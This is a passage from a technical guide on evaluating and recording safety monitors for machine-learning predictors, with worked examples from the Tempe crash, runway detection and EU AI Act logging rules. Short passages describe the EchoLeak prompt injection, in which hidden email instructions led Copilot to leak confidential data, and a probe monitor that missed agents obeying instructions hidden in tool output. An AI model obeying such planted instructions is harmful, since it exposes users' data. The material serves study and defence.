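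The recorded data show how little time remained:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar first detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
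| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its previous positions. It therefore failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's lane. The operator was looking down from six seconds to about one second before impact and braked only after the collision.

The one-second delay was only one of the problems. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. The software had already lost much more time by misjudging her path.

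After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference between the radars. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk.

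Uber later shortened the suppression period in steps and then removed it. It also allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash, so this is little evidence about false alarms at the original speeds.

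## Testing the monitor before relying on it

Engineers should rely on a monitor only if a test shows that the system is safer with it than without it, and that the loss of service is acceptable. The second condition matters because a car that stops at every alarm may have fewer collisions just by driving very little. A test is also the best chance to count the errors the monitor misses, since the test's labels show which predictions were wrong. But many published evaluations report only how well the anomaly score ranks errors above acceptable predictions.

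### What the area under the curve measures

AUROC is the chance that a random error scores higher than a random acceptable prediction. It is also the area under the curve that engineers get when they lower the threshold step by step and plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The curve climbs from 0% on both axes to 100% on both, so the area under it is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates.

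Almost all of that range is irrelevant to the car, which is limited to one false alarm an hour, or a rate of about 0.003%. The part of the graph below that rate contributes at most 0.00003 to the AUROC. Suppose monitor A scores 80% of errors above every acceptable prediction and scores the other 20% at random. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Monitor B scores every error above 90% of the acceptable predictions but below the other 10%, so its AUROC is also 0.9. At a false-alarm rate of 0.003%, A catches 80% of errors and B catches none.

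*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a real monitor that resembles B. It used a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent tried each case ten times, and the monitor's AUROC over single attempts was 0.922. Gao then set a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. The monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao considers the test too small because the plan called for at least 40 such cases. Monitors with similarly high AUROCs were more useful on two other tasks. With AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, they caught 64% and 72% of the targets at the same setting.

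One remedy is to average the detection rate only over low false-alarm rates. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025) does this for monitors that listen for faulty machines, averaging over false-alarm rates up to 10%. On that measure A scores 0.81 and B scores zero. But 10% is still more than 3,000 times the rate the car can tolerate, so it is better to report the detection rate at the threshold engineers intend to use.

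Another common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (recall is the detection rate). Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common errors are in the test. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that watch reinforcement-learning agents, pairs each anomalous score with one clean score. In a balanced test like this, the monitor whose precision was 0.94% when one prediction in 10,000 was an error would have a precision of 99%.

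### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that compare the system with and without its monitor:

safety gain = hazard without the monitor − hazard with the monitor

residual hazard = hazard with the monitor − hazard with a perfect predictor

availability cost = useful operation without the monitor − useful operation with it

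In the simplest version, each wrong prediction counts as one unit of hazard unless the monitor rejects it, and each acceptable prediction that the monitor rejects counts as one unit of lost service. Engineers then divide each total by the number of predictions. Here are ten invented predictions:

| Prediction | Correct? | Harm if the system uses it | Alarm? | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
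| 1 | yes | 0 | no | – |
| 2 | no | 0.1 | yes | safety gain |
| 3 | yes | 0 | no | – |
| 4 | yes | 0 | yes | availability cost |
| 5 | no | 1.0 | no | residual hazard |
| 6 | yes | 0 | no | – |
| 7 | yes | 0 | no | – |
| 8 | no | 0.1 | yes | safety gain |
| 9 | yes | 0 | no | – |
| 10 | yes | 0 | no | – |

The safety gain is 2/10 = 0.2, the residual hazard is 1/10 = 0.1, and the availability cost is 1/10 = 0.1. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.3, the share of predictions that are wrong. The detection rate is the safety gain divided by this total, or 67%.

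Errors are rarely equally dangerous. When we weight each error by the harm in the third column, the safety gain falls to (0.1 + 0.1)/10 = 0.02 and the residual hazard stays at 0.1, so the monitor removed only a sixth of the harm even though it caught two-thirds of the errors.

Engineers should also compare a monitor with one that flags predictions at random. Flagging a random 30% of predictions catches about 30% of the errors, so a monitor is informative only if the share of errors it catches is larger than the share of predictions it flags. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) makes this comparison for monitors that use weather, time of day and image quality to predict when an object detector will miss something. Random flagging gave a safety gain of 0.202 at an availability cost of 0.236, and a standard statistical classifier gave nearly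 the same result, with a gain of 0.185 and a cost of 0.208.

Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, which uses fuzzy rules, rejected far fewer images. But when they counted only misses of a stopped car ahead, its safety gain was zero and its availability cost was 0.03. This result does not support their conclusion that the monitor can enhance safety. Their figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor of the same detector on the same images, but in their first comparison the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

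Beating random alarms is only a minimum, since Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that it does not make intervening worthwhile.

Results for single predictions can also look much better than results for the whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that meets a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and image noise. The monitor checked image contrast and looked for detections that appeared suddenly. The car stopped whenever the monitor raised an alarm.

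| How they scored the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When evaluated frame by frame, the monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard with little downside. In the simulated drives, it prevented only about four of eight accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The set-up partly caused that loss, because the car never restarted after an alarm, so one early false alarm ended the run.

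Rejecting a good prediction can reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor that can reject the landing sites a drone chooses in an emergency. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when scored on individual sites, but about a third when scored on where the drone came down.

### Three monitors for runway detection

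In 2026, Dario and colleagues used the three measures to test monitors for a model that detects runways in images taken during landing. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the model had seen in training. The detector itself found runways with a precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781. An image counted as hazardous if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one.

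Without a monitor, the residual hazard was 0.202, meaning that the detector was wrong on about one image in five. The recall of 0.781 implies a slightly higher error rate, because each image contained one runway and the detector would have missed it in 21.9% of images. Dario and colleagues may have used different settings for the two calculations.

One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range intended for landing. Another flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. A third compared the detector's internal features with those recorded for correct detections in training. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

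| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 20% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 20% |
| Position and internal features | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 37% |
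| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 48% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but reduced availability by about 0.3. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other but that the system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same share of images at random would catch about 41%. Only the internal-features monitor did much better than chance, catching 20% of errors while rejecting 11% of images. Adding the image-statistics monitor to the other two rejected another 13% of images. About 18% of these were errors, the same share as among all the images the other two had accepted, so on this test set the image-statistics monitor did no better than random rejection.

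### Artificially corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images by adding brightness, fog, noise or one of two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. On the original images, these two had caught the same number of errors, but the internal-features monitor had reduced availability less than half as much. On the corrupted images, the image-statistics monitor caught more errors in 14 of the 15 conditions, often several times as many.

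The monitor reduced the residual hazard largely by rejecting everything. In five conditions it rejected every image, which brings the residual hazard to zero however well or badly the detector performs. Under the lightest noise, the detector was still right on 68% of images, but the monitor rejected practically all of those too.

The internal-features monitor failed in the opposite way. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of these errors while rejecting 46% of the correct detections, which is worse than raising alarms at random. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor depends on the model, so disturbances that affect the model also affect the monitor. The monitor uses the features of detected objects, so it may also have had no input when the detector found no runway.

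Which monitor looks better therefore depends on the share of test images that are corrupted. If half of the images have medium blur and the rest are unaltered, the image-statistics monitor has a safety gain of 0.23, against 0.07 for the internal-features monitor. If only 1% are blurred, the gains are 0.045 and 0.041, respectively. At that rate, the image-statistics monitor catches about four more errors per 1,000 images than the internal-features monitor, but also rejects about 88 more correct detections. Engineers should report results separately for each condition and weight each result by how often they expect that condition in operation.

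Synthetic corruption is an easy way to find out how a predictor fails. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared image-segmentation models on artificially corrupted images and on photographs taken in real bad weather. Average performance on the two was strongly correlated, although the strength of the correlation varied with the type of corruption. This supports using synthetic images to compare predictors, but it does not establish that a monitor will recognise real fog as readily as artificial fog, which may have a regular statistical pattern that makes it easier to detect.

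### What zero false alarms can prove

*Taming Silent Failures* reports a much better result. Its FAME monitor was tested on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The main rule was that an object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed silently 31 times. FAME caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In 100 normal scenarios with good visibility, it raised no false alarms.

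Because there were only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 79% to 99%. The test also favoured the monitor, because a run counted as a failure when the detector broke the same rule that FAME checks. The reported false-alarm figure covers only the nominal scenarios, not the 69 difficult ones in which the detector did not fail. Engineers would also need to know whether each of the 29 alarms came early enough for the car to respond.

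For the false-alarm rate, *Taming Silent Failures* gives an upper bound of 3.6%. Suppose the true probability of a false alarm in a scenario is p. If the scenarios are independent, the probability of seeing none in n scenarios is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely this result becomes. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 2.5%:

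(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 3.6%

With no false alarms observed, the lower end can only be zero, so engineers often put the whole 5% on the upper side. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the condition (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 becomes

n × p ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

Under the rule of three, if an event does not occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The same calculation explains a minimum sample size in Gao's work. Engineers need at least 59 independent acceptable cases to set a threshold and be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%, close to the 60 that the rule gives. For one task Gao had only 23, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

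A bound on false alarms per scenario is of little use for estimating how many would occur in a day's driving. If each FAME scenario lasted one minute, the 100 nominal scenarios would total 1.7 hours, and the upper bound would be 3/1.7, or about 1.8 false alarms an hour.

Suppose the requirement is at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives λT ≈ 3, so the engineers need

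T ≈ 3 / (1/1,000) = 3,000 hours

without a single false alarm. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 150,000 km. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 4,700 hours in total, and if two occur, about 6,300.

A monitor that only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 3,000 hours without a false alarm. To have a 90% chance of passing, a monitor needs a true rate of about one false alarm in 28,000 hours.

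A hundred cars can collect 3,000 hours of driving in 30 hours each, but these are not 3,000 independent hours if the cars all drive the same road in the same weather. Engineers can also run the monitor on recorded drives, where they can count false alarms without braking a real car. If they change the threshold after seeing the results, they need new recordings to test it.

The rule of three also applies to missed errors. To support a claim that its miss rate is at most 1%, a monitor must catch about 300 independent hazardous errors without missing any, but FAME's test contained 31 failures.

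### Faults that inflate test results

A threshold that engineers tune on the test data will look better than it is. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* measures how much tuning depends on knowing the test in advance, using 24 image-classification monitors and nine kinds of disturbance, including unfamiliar objects, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds did best when the tuning data included examples of the disturbance used in the test. Adding the eight other disturbances instead worked no better than tuning only on ordinary images. How engineers choose the threshold also matters. When the method maximised the F1 score without correcting for unequal numbers of errors and correct predictions, the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments.

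Engineers can expose this fault by freezing the threshold and running the monitor on data from new places and conditions. In Gao's test on hidden instructions, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao set these thresholds without using the test data, so even a threshold set properly can miss its target when conditions change.

Counting scenarios instead of hours can make a high false-alarm rate look low. If a monitor raises a false alarm in 3% of one-minute scenarios, and the scenarios are independent, the chance of at least one in an hour is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 84%. A test report that omits the total duration may have this problem. Near-duplicates make a test look larger than it is. The 2,212 runway images show only 79 runways, so they contain far less evidence than 2,212 independent images would. Dario and colleagues kept all images of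 a runway together when they divided their training data, because a random split would have put near-copies on both sides. Engineers should also count runways, drives or patients instead of images when they calculate confidence bounds.

Other tests label an image as an error because it is out-of-distribution, whether or not the predictor was wrong. Under this scoring, every correct runway detection that the image-statistics monitor rejected for light noise would count as a success for the monitor. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin and colleagues) compared six monitors in 54 tests, and the ranking changed when the monitors were scored against the model's real errors. The monitor that caught the most real errors did not stand out under out-of-distribution scoring. Many of these detectors are also unreliable at identifying out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution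 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the detectors mistake uncertainty or unusual internal features for unfamiliar inputs, and that larger models and more data do not solve this. Engineers can check whether the labels have inflated a result by keeping the same alarms and recalculating the detection and false-alarm rates using the predictor's actual errors.

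A monitor can also miss the same things the predictor misses. FAME's main rule applies to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians. In both of the failures FAME missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. *Taming Silent Failures* proposes a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But checking that rule requires the object's true class, which is available in the simulator but not on the road. A car would need another source for it, such as a lidar tracker that recognises walking.

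An overall detection rate of 93.5% hides this weakness. Engineers can find it by sorting the missed errors by cause, using labels that come from neither the predictor nor the monitor. They can also insert errors of this kind, for example by relabelling pedestrians as statues in the detector's output. If the monitor misses nearly all of them, a larger test with few such errors will only make the overall rate more precise.

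## Recording flagged cases

Engineers know which predictions were wrong in a test, but in operation they find out later, if at all, and only from what the system saved. If a car stores only the time of an alarm, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model made a hazardous error or a cyclist really did swerve across two lanes.

### The rolling buffer

An alarm usually comes after the events that explain it, so a recorder that starts at the alarm misses them. The recorder therefore has to run all the time. It works in five steps:

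1. The recorder writes all incoming data to a buffer that holds, say, the last 30 seconds. New data overwrite the oldest.
2. A trigger, such as an alarm, freezes the contents of the buffer.
3. Recording continues for a set time, say 15 seconds.
4. The software joins both parts into one file and seals it. It computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and signs the code with a secret key.
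5. The car sends the file to a server when it has a good connection, and deletes its own copy only after the server has checked the hash.

A second buffer should take over as soon as the first one freezes, because one event often follows another. The recorder also needs a backup power supply, since a crash can cut the main supply before it finishes writing the file.

The slowest trigger determines how long the buffer has to be. The cumulative-sum detector in the earlier example raised its alarm 4.8 seconds after the predictor began to fail, so a five-second buffer would hold only 0.2 seconds from before the failure. In the Tempe crash, the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. A five-second buffer that froze at the collision would have lost that detection and the software's first classification of her as a vehicle.

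In this car, the recording has to continue for at least three seconds after the trigger so that engineers can compare the whole flagged path with where the vehicle actually went.

### Why the car cannot keep everything

The data rates in this example are invented:

| Data | Rate | Eight hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 320 MB/s | 9.2 TB |
| Lidar and radar | 79 MB/s | 2.3 TB |
| Predictions, scores and vehicle state | 1 MB/s | 0.03 TB |
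| Total | 400 MB/s | 11.5 TB |

At 50 km/h the total comes to about 29 GB per kilometre. This is realistic, since *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) gives 33.3 GB per kilometre for the sensors in its research project. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the car would need more than ten days to upload the data from one day's driving.

A 45-second recording takes up 18 GB. With one trigger an hour, the car stores 144 GB a day, or 1.25% of the data, and can upload it in 3.2 hours. The amount stored depends on the false-alarm rate. With 360 false alarms an hour, as in the earlier example of a 1% false-alarm rate, the 45-second recordings would overlap and the car would record almost everything.

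The records in the last data row of the table are small enough to keep in full, at 29 GB a day. Engineers can use them to compute the residual of every prediction, flagged or not, if the vehicle state includes the tracked positions of other road users. Without the images, however, engineers often cannot find out why a prediction was wrong or notice an object the software never detected.

### What starts a recording

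The monitor's alarm is the obvious trigger for recording, but if it is the only one, the recorder misses every error that the monitor misses. An additional rule can catch some of these errors. For example, the software can compute each path's ADE after three seconds and save the buffer if the ADE exceeds 5 m. By then it is too late to brake, but the buffer still holds the images the predictor used.

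Collisions and hard braking can trigger recording independently of the monitor. Conventional event data recorders work this way, applying fixed thresholds to the car's signals, as Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of triggers in *From Big Data to Fast Data*. A high threshold can miss a gentle contact, though, and both Phoenix collisions happened at low relative speed. These triggers also miss errors that harmed nobody only by luck.

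Passengers, operators and other road users notice events that no rule covers. A passenger can press a button to save the recording, but if someone complains hours later, the buffer has already overwritten the scene. Engineers then have only the small continuous record of the event, unless another camera recorded it, as bus-mounted cameras did in Austin.

All of these triggers select unusual moments, so the recorder should also save some moments at random. Reviewers need these random recordings to estimate how many errors the monitor missed. Two a day would add 36 GB per car.

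The recorder must not skip the random sample when flagged cases fill the disk, or the sample will contain too few difficult days. Each sampled recording should also include its probability of being selected, because a recording sampled at a rate of 1 in 1,000 has to count for ten times as many hours as one sampled at 1 in 100.

Reis, Henle and colleagues propose a different way to choose which scenes to record. The vehicle keeps a summary of the data collected so far and a description of the data set that engineers want, and it records a new scene only if doing so would bring the collection closer to that target. A fleet with thousands of recordings of wet roads would save few more of them. This makes sense for building a training set, though the method has not yet been tested on the road. For safety work it has a drawback. The hundredth repeat of an error adds little variety but is strong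 evidence that the error is common, so a recorder that skips repeats should at least count them.

### Writing triggers in plain language

Someone has to turn a request such as "pedestrians when it's snowy" into software that runs in the car. Engineers usually write this code by hand for each vehicle. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, have a language model do it instead. The model does not write ordinary code. It combines ready-made conditions in a small formal language, so software can check that the trigger is well-formed before it runs. For "more than 5 cars", the trigger has two conditions:

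detect objects of class "car" and call them p

count of p > 5

In the vehicle, a cache holds the latest value of each signal. Each trigger evaluates its conditions when relevant new data arrive, and if any trigger is true, the logger saves the cache with the names of the active triggers. This cache does not contain the lead-up to an event, so an incident recorder would also need a longer buffer.

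The researchers tested 14 requests on 35 hand-labelled street images. The language model wrote each trigger twice. The two versions had a text similarity of 0.97 in the formal language and 0.39 in ordinary code, where 1 means identical. The triggers in the formal language also ran fastest. But they found only 66% of the images they should have found, compared with 76% for ordinary code and 75% for a vision-language model that judged each image directly.

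Thirty-five images are too few to establish how large that gap is, but a recorder that loses a third of the relevant cases is a poor basis for a safety review. The conditions also rely on an object detector, so if it misses a pedestrian, a trigger for pedestrians does not fire and the recorder saves nothing. Such triggers are better suited to collecting known situations than to recording failures.

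### A car that stopped for a poster

Aslam and colleagues built two monitors and a recorder into a Volkswagen ID.3. One learned model detects objects in camera images and another in lidar data. The first monitor compares the class, distance and size that the two models report for each object. It considers only objects inside a zone around the car that depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance, because mismatches further away would cause many pointless alarms. If a difference exceeds a tolerance from the hazard analysis, the monitor raises an alarm. The design then calls for recording the raw sensor data and both models' outputs.

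The researchers placed a box in the car's path in a parking lot and fixed a poster of a car to it. The camera model classified the poster as a truck. The lidar model registered a few points but did not classify them. When the poster entered the zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

A reviewer would need both models' outputs and the images to judge this alarm. The camera model was wrong about the truck, but there was a box in the road, so stopping was reasonable. A reviewer could not establish either fact from a log entry containing only the word "disagreement". The full design has several models vote and excludes the one that the majority contradicts, which is not possible with only two models.

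The second monitor looks for camera images unlike the training data. Aslam and colleagues tested it with a person lying in the road. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, the car stopped, and the recorder saved the scene. After the researchers retrained the model on this recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The retest used the same kind of scene as the recording, so it is weak evidence that the model would recognise other people lying on other roads. The researchers call their tests qualitative and give no detection or false-alarm rates.

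### What a record must contain

Engineers should be able to rerun the predictor on the recorded data and get the same prediction. They also need to know what happened afterward. The table lists what to record for both purposes.

| Item in the record | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Raw input, including the history the model used | Does the error recur when engineers rerun the model, and does a corrected model avoid it? |
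| Output | Which prediction did the car act on? |
| Anomaly score | Was this a clear alarm or a marginal one? |
| Threshold | Why did this score raise an alarm, or fail to? |
| Model version | Which other cars are liable to the same error? |
| Monitor version | Would today's monitor have raised the same alarm? |
| Clock | In what order did things happen? |
| System response | Did the car react, and was it in time? |
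| Operator action | Did a person intervene, and how quickly? |
| Later outcome | Was the prediction wrong? |

A new software release had introduced the fault that led to the Cruise collision with the bus, so an engineer who reran the scene on an older release might have found nothing wrong.

Some alarms cannot be reproduced from the recorded seconds alone, because the monitor keeps a running total. In the earlier cumulative-sum example, the alarm came at the tenth prediction. If the file contains only the last four predictions and the replay starts from zero, the total reaches only 3.7 and never triggers the alarm, which has a threshold of 5. The recorder therefore has to save the total at the start of the file. For a betting test, it has to save how much money the gambler has at that point.

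Monte Carlo dropout makes random choices, so to replay it engineers also need the random seed, the number from which the software generated those choices. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists seeds and exact software versions among the things investigators need to reconstruct an incident.

Clock errors can make sensors appear to disagree in a replay when their measurements were consistent. Suppose the camera's clock is 0.1 s behind the radar's, and a truck is approaching at 100 km/h relative to the car. The truck gets 2.8 m closer in 0.1 s, so in the replay the two sensors appear to place it at positions 2.8 m apart, even if both measured it perfectly.

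A guide for companies by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), applies a list like this to a system that delivers insulin. The record contains the time, type and amount of each dose, the patient's blood glucose before and after, any alerts, other medication, and changes to the prescription or diet. The glucose level after a dose is the outcome, so recording it helps reviewers judge whether the dose was right. The example leaves out the software version, although the guide's general list includes it. Without it, nobody can check whether the current software would still recommend a dose that proved harmful.

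### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires logging for systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and allow the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to monitor its operation.

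Articles 19 and 26, as quoted in AESIA's guide, require both providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless other laws, especially those on data protection, provide otherwise.

Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the input data for searches that led to a match. Like a recorder that saves only alarms, a log that meets this minimum can leave out cases where the system wrongly failed to find a match. Other high-risk systems may be able to comply without storing any raw input, but then nobody could use their logs to rerun a prediction.

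These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now depend on the kind of system:

| Kind of system | When Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
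| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Products under Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Not directly; the law for each sector applies |

The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, to Section B. In return, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Articles 12 and 19, but the Omnibus does not list Article 26, so a factory that uses a robot may not get a matching duty to keep the robot's logs. For aircraft, the Commission must take Article 12 into account when it writes certain aviation rules. For automated cars, the UN rules of June 2026 require a data storage system in each vehicle.

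Medical devices stay in Section A, but the Commission can limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to them where medical-device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. This power does not extend to Article 26.

A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A hospital could therefore buy a risk predictor in 2029 that the Act does not require to log anything, as long as its design has not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when they were first sold.

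### Draft standards

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards, and as of June 2026 neither of the two main ones was final. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had just reached its final draft. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and the listing for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives May 2027 as the publication date. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, manufacturers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

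An earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), divides triggers into three groups. Some come from operation, such as software errors and unusual inputs, others from automated monitoring, such as unfamiliar inputs or a gradual change in the model's behaviour, and the rest from human oversight. None of its headings for triggers mentions random samples, so engineers should add them themselves. The draft requires manufacturers to justify the accuracy of their timestamps and to specify what happens when the log's memory is full.

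The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. This is useful for monitors because the failure may be something missing, such as an alarm that fails to sound or a pedestrian wrongly dropped from the object list.

### How long to keep the data, and who may see it

Six months of flagged recordings from the car in the example take up 26 TB. Keeping all its recordings for six months would take up 2,100 TB and would include the faces, number plates and daily routines of everyone the car passed. Investigators want to keep as much as possible for as long as possible, but the people in the recordings benefit from early deletion.

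As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose that companies store an AI agent's complete logs for a limited period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. The initial period would be longer where harm is more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps people with financial decisions. Incident reports would contain only redacted logs, but investigators could request the full versions.

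Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public notices described the attack but not why the safeguards failed. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or its filters may have let them through. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning, its outputs, and a log of changes to the defences. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. They did not test whether investigators with these records identify causes more reliably.

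The right retention period depends on how soon harm becomes visible. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Thirty days is long enough for a collision, but the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for high-risk systems. Even six months is too short if a model wrongly rates a patient's cancer risk as low and the tumour appears two years later. Under the European draft standard, if a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

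Some companies also agree to store no data from approved customers. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that strict conditions for such agreements could at least reduce misuse.

Redaction can also interfere with rerunning a prediction, because blurring a pedestrian's face changes the input and may change the predictor's output. The company therefore has to keep the original as long as anyone may need to rerun the prediction. It can encrypt the original, restrict access to a few investigators and log each access, while reviewers who only need to see what happened work with the blurred copy.

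### What the people did

Most logs record the machine's inputs, outputs, versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is not enough for Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. It proposes also recording when authority passed between person and system, whether people did the required checks, how they corrected misunderstandings, and who made the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot. These two examples are little evidence that the extra records would improve investigations, but the Tempe crash supports the argument.

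Investigators of the Tempe crash could not have explained the operator's late reaction from a log of the controls alone. They also had to know that the operator had been looking down. A record of whether the car or the operator was responsible for braking at each moment would also have shown the one-second period when the car suppressed its own braking without alerting the operator.

The log should have room for reasons as well as actions. The nurses on the children's ward often had good reason not to respond to an alarm, and a log that contained only "no response" would make their sound judgement look like neglect. A short list of reasons that staff can select with one tap would distinguish sound judgement from neglect, although people in a hurry may tap whichever reason comes first.

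Recording people at work is intrusive, especially if a camera films a driver's face all day. The rolling buffer reduces the intrusion because it overwrites the footage after 30 seconds unless a trigger saves it.

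## Reviewing flagged cases and estimating what was missed

Suppose a monitor has scored 1,000,000 predictions and flagged 2,000 of them. Reviewers check the recordings of the flagged cases and find 300 hazardous errors, so precision is 15%. That figure depends on how consistently the reviewers label the cases, and it does not measure how many errors are among the 998,000 unflagged predictions.

### The review procedure

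Reviewers start by grouping repeated alarms about the same road user into episodes. If an episode contains ten alarms on average, they watch 200 episodes instead of 2,000 cases. The record should keep the number of alarms in each episode, because engineers need it to calculate precision per prediction.

Next, reviewers rank the episodes by the harm that could have followed, so that if time runs out, only the least dangerous cases are left. The anomaly score is a poor guide to harm, because a wildly implausible path for a parked car can score higher than a slightly wrong path for a child at the kerb. Precision estimated from the top-ranked cases alone would be distorted, so reviewers should also label a random sample of the rest.

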